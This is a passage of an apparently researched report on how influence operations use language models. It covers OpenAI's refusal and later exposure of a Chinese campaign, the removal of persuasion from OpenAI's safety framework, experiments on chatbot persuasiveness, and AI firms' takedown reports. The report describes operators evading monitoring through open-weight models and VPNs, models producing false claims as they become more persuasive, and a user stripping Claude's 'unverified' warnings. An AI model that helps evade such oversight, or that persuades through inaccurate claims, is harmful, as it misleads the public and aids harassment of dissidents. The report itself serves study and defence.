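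Hardly anyone saw the campaign's content. By 28 November, none of the videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views. The most viewed image on Pixiv had 108, and the posts on X typically drew no reaction. OpenAI may have missed some of the activity, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The same user had ChatGPT edit other status reports, which described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". One put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Together the teams used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports referred to over 100 tactics, many meant to wear down critics of the Chinese Communist Party rather than persuade anyone. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone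 photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. They filed thousands of abuse reports against another critic, Hui Bo, and created accounts that imitated his. According to the user, some posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident living in the United States.

These claims come from an official, or someone close to officials, whose superiors presumably wanted to hear of success. OpenAI could not verify all of them, but several match public evidence. Voice of America had reported on the false obituaries in 2023, and Hui Bo's account on X was restricted when OpenAI looked. The reports also include poor results. One recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment may have done more damage, since the user also described dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely.

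### What the refusal achieved

The refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi and is unlikely to have delayed it by more than two weeks. The operators had plenty of staff and probably had access to other models. One monthly report mentioned experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons of Takaichi as AI-generated. This is consistent with displacement, in which operators refused by one model switch to another, but does not prove it, because OpenAI could not confirm the experiments and nobody has shown which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi.

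Refusal training is the only one of the developer's three barriers that comes with an open-weight model, and the DeepSeek results suggest that it can offer little protection. Musser estimates that monitoring adds little to an operator's costs when a good open-weight model is available, and the same applies to refusals.

The refusal may have made the campaign slightly worse. In November, accounts began using a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, so the first version was evidently a little clumsy, and ChatGPT could have caught that. But the main problem was that the operation posted from new accounts that platforms kept removing, and better Japanese would not have given them an audience. We can't know how the campaign would have done with ChatGPT's help, but its failure is poor evidence that the refusal worked.

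Exposure of the campaign was the more valuable result, and it came more from OpenAI's monitoring than from the refusal. OpenAI learned how the campaign had gone because the user came back, still had an account, and entered internal paperwork into a system that OpenAI could inspect. OpenAI could also have seen the plan if ChatGPT had helped with it. If OpenAI had closed the account immediately after the first request, it would have missed the later report on the campaign. Leaving a suspicious account open can therefore sometimes help investigators, but it also risks letting the user do more harm.

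The exposure set the operators back somewhat. OpenAI banned the account and published the hashtags and tactics, which platforms and targeted dissidents can now look for. Other operators also learned not to use American chatbots for their paperwork. If they do all of this work on their own machines instead, Western AI companies will lose this source of evidence, whether or not the operations become less effective.

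The case also shows that a model can refuse one task and still help with a closely related one. ChatGPT declined to plan the operation but edited the user's reports on such operations, presumably because editing reports looks like ordinary office work.

One case doesn't show how often refusals deter people. If someone gives up after a refusal, there is no campaign to investigate, and OpenAI has little to report about someone who moves to another model and never returns. Refusals probably deter a bored amateur more than a police department with hundreds of staff. The published cases come mostly from organised operators, so they may understate the overall effect of refusals.

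### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI now depends on these safeguards more than it once planned to. It uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so it could in principle have held back a model for being too persuasive.

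In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the danger meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
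- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they fail. The most likely one is severity, because it is hard to estimate the deaths or financial losses from a manipulated election. They may also fail the requirement that the harm be new, because governments ran large influence operations well before 2021. Measurement seems less of a problem, since researchers regularly measure persuasion in experiments, though it is harder to say what score would signal a disaster.

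OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would address the rest through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Several critics interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies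 dropping risks from their guidelines just as their models approach them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even moved persuasion to the framework's list of risks for continued research.

An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, so handling it through terms of service is reasonable.

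This defence is fairly strong for influence operations. A laboratory test of persuasiveness could not have predicted that the posts about Takaichi would go unseen, and monitoring did uncover the campaign. The defence is weaker for a model that is unusually persuasive in conversation with ordinary users, where there may be no suspicious account to close. A test before release could detect this, but the framework no longer requires one.

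OpenAI has since partly returned to the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. But the framework defines three tiers of danger for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind (2025) went further in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework and promised more work on measuring it.

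OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had possibly reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and that another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber rating on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework.

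## How persuasive machine-written text is

A model can write what the operator wants without changing what readers think. Researchers measure the text's effect on readers with randomised experiments. They recruit people, usually through a survey company that pays participants, and randomly assign them to receive a persuasive message or join a control group. With enough people, the two groups start out with similar views on average. Everyone then answers the same questions, and any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance is the effect of the message.

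Researchers usually state the effect in percentage points, which can mean two things. In some experiments, people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. If the average is 50 in the control group and 58 among those who read the message, the effect is 8 points, whether everyone became slightly more supportive or a few people became much more supportive. Other experiments count the people who agree with a statement, so 8 points means that 8 more people in every 100 agree.

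The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In many chatbot experiments, the control group talks to a model about a non-political topic, so the comparison excludes any effect of chatting itself.

### Single messages

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six short articles, each on a different topic, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples, and had it write three versions. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics. Their opinions on the other four topics served as the control.

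Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with its main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. When a person removed the two articles (of 18) that failed to make the intended point, agreement with GPT-3's version rose to 45.6%, and when a fluent English speaker improved the prompts, it rose to 46.4%. Neither figure differed significantly from the one for the original propaganda.

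With improved prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. This figure overstates how persuasive the machine-written text was. The researchers picked the best articles using survey results, which a propagandist would not have before publication, and some of those articles probably scored well by chance.

The 19-point increase is large, partly because of the topics. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Few Americans probably had a firm view on that, and many may have believed the only article they had ever read about it. Respondents also gave their opinions in the same session, so the survey did not measure how long the effect lasted.

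*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested whether people can recognise false tweets. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the 697 participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by humans and 0.89 for those written by GPT-3. The difference is statistically significant but small, and participants caught most falsehoods of both kinds. They could not tell which tweets a machine had written. GPT-3's accurate tweets were also easier to understand than the human ones, so the qualities that made its writing effective helped true messages as well as false ones.

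Models newer than GPT-3 have not made single messages much more persuasive. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that short machine-written messages shifted attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. But larger models bring smaller and smaller improvements, according to *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), the results for 200-word messages imply effects of about 7 points for both GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.5. These effects cannot be compared directly with GPT-3's 19 points, because they are changes in average ratings on British political issues, while the GPT-3 figure is based on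 the share of people who accepted an obscure claim.

Better models may have had little room to improve on human propaganda in this format. GPT-3 came close to matching it in 2021, and Wack and colleagues found that the DC Weekly articles they tested were about as persuasive after the site began using a language model as before.

### Conversations

A chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to a reader's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this helps in three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 responses. Participants exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations took nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). A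 month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result is probably the better guide, because it appeared with two models in very large samples, and a smaller experiment can easily miss a difference of three points.

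Models trained with more computation were more persuasive in conversation, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone, and had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

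An operator can therefore avoid monitored models without losing much persuasiveness. But copying the method takes work, because the model that selected the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 people talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversation lasted three rounds, and the model had instructions to be respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump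 voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The broadcaster Polskie Radio reported that these shifts were about four times as large as those earlier experiments had found for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

The shifts were larger elsewhere, averaging about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American gives the samples as roughly 1,500 and 2,100 people, and reports that the largest shift came in a 500-person test about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that voters had heard less about psychedelics than about Trump, and so started with weaker opinions.

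### Against human experts

None of this shows whether a model persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, and the best persuaders won up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

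| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

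The models won largely because they write quickly. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment probably exaggerated this advantage a little, because nobody could paste text and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Staff at a real influence operation can paste prepared answers.

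In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them gave their opinions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with a model can therefore have a small effect that lasts for most of a year. This persistence also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since that would be unlikely to last for months. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would increase the effect or at least keep it from fading.

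### From opinions to actions

Giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, so researchers have also measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

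The prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, and suggest that the two work differently. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

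The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in who responded, because it comes from comparing 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. In the second, all eight strategies were within 7.5 points of each other on signing, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. Still, many influence operations try to stir up people who already agree with them, and experiments that measure only changed opinions could miss that effect.

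A model also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the 2026 experiments on human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, and a model may be much less effective when the action takes more money or effort.

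### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The 2025 experiments on political issues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with an average increase in persuasion of 0.3 points.

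Many of those claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 of them for accuracy, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

- With the instruction to provide facts, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
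- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The average combination had an effect of 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce many claims, since it runs out of good ones and starts to include bad ones. The evidence gives less support to the idea that lies persuade better than truths. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it did not become more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction increased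 the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and that people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. A propagandist apparently neither gains nor loses persuasive power by using false claims instead of true ones. This matters most when the message itself is false and few true facts support it.

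Persuasive text does not have to be less accurate. When the 2025 team trained open-weight models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. In 2026, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Telling a model to be truthful doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, models told to be truthful still made more false claims for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones in all three countries, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reported.

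### What personal targeting adds

A common fear is that models will use personal data to write a different message for each voter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* gave this fear some early support. Across four studies, messages that ChatGPT tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

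The best-known evidence is from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned topics and sides at random. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and took about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received basic information about the participant, including age, gender, education and political affiliation.

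When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans, with a wide 95% interval of 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Human debaters did no better with the information than without it, though they had very little time to use it.

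The study supports the claim that GPT-4 with personal information beat ordinary people in a short debate, but not that the information was the reason. The original article said that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. The researchers withdrew that claim in September 2026 in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) because they had made a calculation error, and the correct p-value was 0.07 instead of 0.04. The estimated benefit of targeting is still large, at 49%, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to 128%.

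Larger experiments suggest that personalisation adds little to persuasion. The 2025 British team tried three methods, ranging from telling the model what the participant thought and why to training it on personal data from thousands of conversations. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), an improvement of about 5% on the average effect of 9.4 points. No method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

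Personal data may add little in a conversation, because people tell the chatbot what they think as they talk. These experiments don't rule out that richer data, such as someone's private messages, could be more useful than age and party. But on present evidence, an operator would gain more by getting people to talk to a chatbot than by buying personal data about them.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

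Most of these experiments concern political opinions, which are neither true nor false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model can make people believe falsehoods, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

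In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size could be due to chance. The experiment had no separate control group, because earlier work had found that an unrelated conversation hardly changes such beliefs. In a second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, argued for the theory in 97% of cases and was about as effective as the version without them.

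Debunking did have some advantages over promoting a theory. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When the researchers asked participants to write mock social media posts, the debunking conversations improved the posts a great deal, while the conversations promoting a theory had little effect on them. After the first experiment, a model told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims, which lowered their belief to almost 6 points below where it had started. A real propagandist would not send such a correction, so someone else would have to find the people who had been misled and persuade them to have a second conversation.

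In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them stayed about the same. Only 6% of the claims in the conversations promoting the theories were clearly false, so a model can apparently mislead people somewhat with a selection of mostly true statements. A company that runs a model on its own servers could add the accuracy instruction, and GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, almost always refused to promote the theories. Neither safeguard would restrain an operator with an open-weight model.

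The same technique began as a way to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people explain why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discuss it with a chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that belief fell by 22% and describes the reduction as durable. The follow-up took place two months later. The effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence.

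Changing one belief does not necessarily make people better at spotting the next falsehood. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge real and fake news items over a month and discuss some of them with a chatbot. Accuracy improved by 21% while they had the chatbot's help. But on new items without help, it was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The researchers suspect that people had come to rely on the chatbot. The study was small and compared participants with their own earlier scores on different items, so boredom or harder items could also explain part of the decline.

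Debunking also depends on trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT is less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people think it is politically biased. Someone spreading a falsehood could therefore make chatbots less able to correct it by portraying them as biased.

### Outside the survey

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to read the message or talk to the chatbot, and in the contest with human experts, the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Someone who comes across a propaganda post on a phone can scroll past it in a second. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, nearly all of the cost went to finding people willing to talk. The laboratory figures therefore measure the effect on people who are already attentive, and they overstate the effect on a whole audience, most of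 whom ignore the message.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one point, well below most chatbot results. The figures are not directly comparable, because an advertisement takes only seconds and reaches people who did not ask for it. A fair comparison would count everyone offered a chatbot conversation, including those who declined.

Real audiences also hear from the other side. If each campaign in the American experiment had reached the same number of its opponent's supporters, the shifts of 3.9 and 2.3 points would mostly have cancelled out, leaving an average shift of 0.8 points towards Harris. Access to the best models would matter more if only one side had it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few models, the companies that build them gain influence, because they can decide which positions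 a model will argue for.

Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to offer little protection. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments were persuaded even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the debate study, GPT-4's opponents recognised it as a machine about three-quarters of the time. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

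## What influence operations use language models for

Most of the direct evidence on whether propagandists use language models, and what for, comes from AI companies rather than from experiments on persuasion, which cannot show either. The companies look for customers who seem to be working for an influence operation, close their accounts, and publish some of what they find.

OpenAI's first report devoted to influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), describes five that the company caught in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel. All five used the models to write text, and some also asked for names and biographies for fake accounts, summaries of social media posts, or help debugging code. None used the models for all its writing. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator,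 said in NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* that the operators were mixing human and machine text.

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks, but that count includes hackers, scammers and people designing surveillance tools. Only two of the seven case studies in the October report were influence operations, compared with six of ten in the June report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing similar reports in 2025. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers nine influence operations, several in great detail.

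### How investigators build a case

Some cases start with software that screens prompts and answers for signs of abuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators also look for patterns across large numbers of conversations, using tools that summarise them. Others start with a tip. Meta pointed OpenAI to a Chinese network writing posts on both sides of the American argument over tariffs, and OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip that led to an operator in Kenya.

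The investigators then compare what the user asked for with what appeared online. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes several ChatGPT users who wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), because OpenAI blocks access from Russia. They asked for social media comments, mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that the writer was Russian. OpenAI found the resulting comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. A person can draft a political comment for many innocent reasons and never post it, but a match shows that someone published the text and under what name.

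Most of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" rated Russia favourably. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the investigators had to rely on public sources to trace them. They checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Some of the copies carried the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another called Germany's traffic-light coalition, named after its parties' colours, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the text was probably machine-translated from Russian or a related language.

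The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* later provided some outside confirmation. The institute's website listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

Establishing who is behind an operation is often harder. OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT users were very likely in Russia, but it found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences. It could not determine how they were connected to the Russian users. Operators sometimes reveal who they are. The people behind three Iranian accounts that Anthropic banned had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get access, but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

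Outside researchers can also correct the companies' findings. In 2024, OpenAI believed that a Russian operation called "Stop News" had formed partnerships with several British websites. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships probably never existed. The operators had apparently used technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered its estimate of how far the operation had spread in its October 2025 report.

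### Comments in bulk

The simplest use of a model is to write many short comments. OpenAI traced one such campaign, which it called "High Five", to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write large batches of comments on each theme that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte. The comments were typically up to ten words long, and fake accounts posted thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook.

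Musser's cost calculation suggests that a model saves little on comments this short, but the operators evidently thought using one was worthwhile. Perhaps nobody checked the comments individually, or perhaps inventing hundreds of variations on a theme takes a person much longer than typing them.

Influence operations use language models to write comments that can make a post look popular or an accusation look widely believed. In an operation probably run from China, which OpenAI called "Sneer Review", a TikTok account posted a video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators had ChatGPT write 220 comments in English and Urdu. The video displayed 199 comments, so the operation probably posted most of them.

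The accounts were less convincing than the text they posted. One with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. These mismatches gave investigators a signal that did not depend on the wording of the comments, as Goldstein and colleagues had expected.

The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned asked Claude for 50 tweets at a time and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator had already decided on the messages and hashtags, and often supplied drafts for Claude to make more natural. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Political deception seems to have been a sideline to the operator's ordinary marketing, as it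 was for Comm&Sense, which also had ChatGPT write commercial material.

### Translating and rewriting the news

Operators also use models to work in languages they do not know well. One of the Russian operations in OpenAI's first report, Doppelganger, generated comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, and had articles translated into English and French. Stop News's operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and asked it to turn them into video scripts, then translate the scripts into French for African audiences. A caption in one of the videos had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Someone had apparently transcribed the soundtrack, and nobody with good French had read the result.

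A more elaborate technique is to give real news stories a political slant. The largest example is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

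The agency's software sent Claude standardised requests that specified the format of the answer, an exact length, and three or four links to other articles on the same site, which help a site rank higher in search results. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. Anthropic concluded that the agency took whichever side its clients paid for.

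The French network's output was modest, at about 127 articles per site. DC Weekly alone published more than twice the network's total in eight months, much of it by copying. The network's advantage over a copying operation was its range of languages and political positions.

The network was easy to trace because it registered its websites from France within ten weeks and hosted them all in the same place. On 11 September 2025, several of them also published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more of the clients had an interest in that conflict. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, but only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total, were about the country. The stronger evidence for this suspicion is that, in the first few weeks, most of the fake accounts following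 the network had ties to Congo, and its Congolese news account was the most popular.

Established media use the same methods. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were producing material for Russian state outlets. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread invented accusations against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

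A second user wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. A third, who worked for a state-owned outlet, produced headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live television, partly from material supplied by the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these texts went on air. In one case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

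These newsrooms already had editors and an audience, so the model mainly helped individual employees write faster. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output passed through Claude. Some of that output was open state propaganda, which is not by itself an influence operation in the strict sense. The deception was in the supposedly independent channels and the chain of outlets that hid where a claim came from.

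### Invented journalists and borrowed identities

Propagandists have long invented journalists, and a language model can quickly supply the biography, the posting history and the answers to strangers. An operation that probably originated in China, and that OpenAI called "VAGue Focus", used ChatGPT to write biographies and posts for X accounts posing as journalists and analysts. Some claimed to work for "Focus Lens News", supposedly an independent European outlet, and for a Turkish consultancy whose English website had the Chinese characters for "contact us" in its menu. The operators privately described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. They had ChatGPT translate offers of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy, although OpenAI could not confirm that anyone received one.

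An influence operation can also place articles in real publications under the names of invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. This takes more effort than posting on its own website, since an editor has to accept each article, but the publication already has readers.

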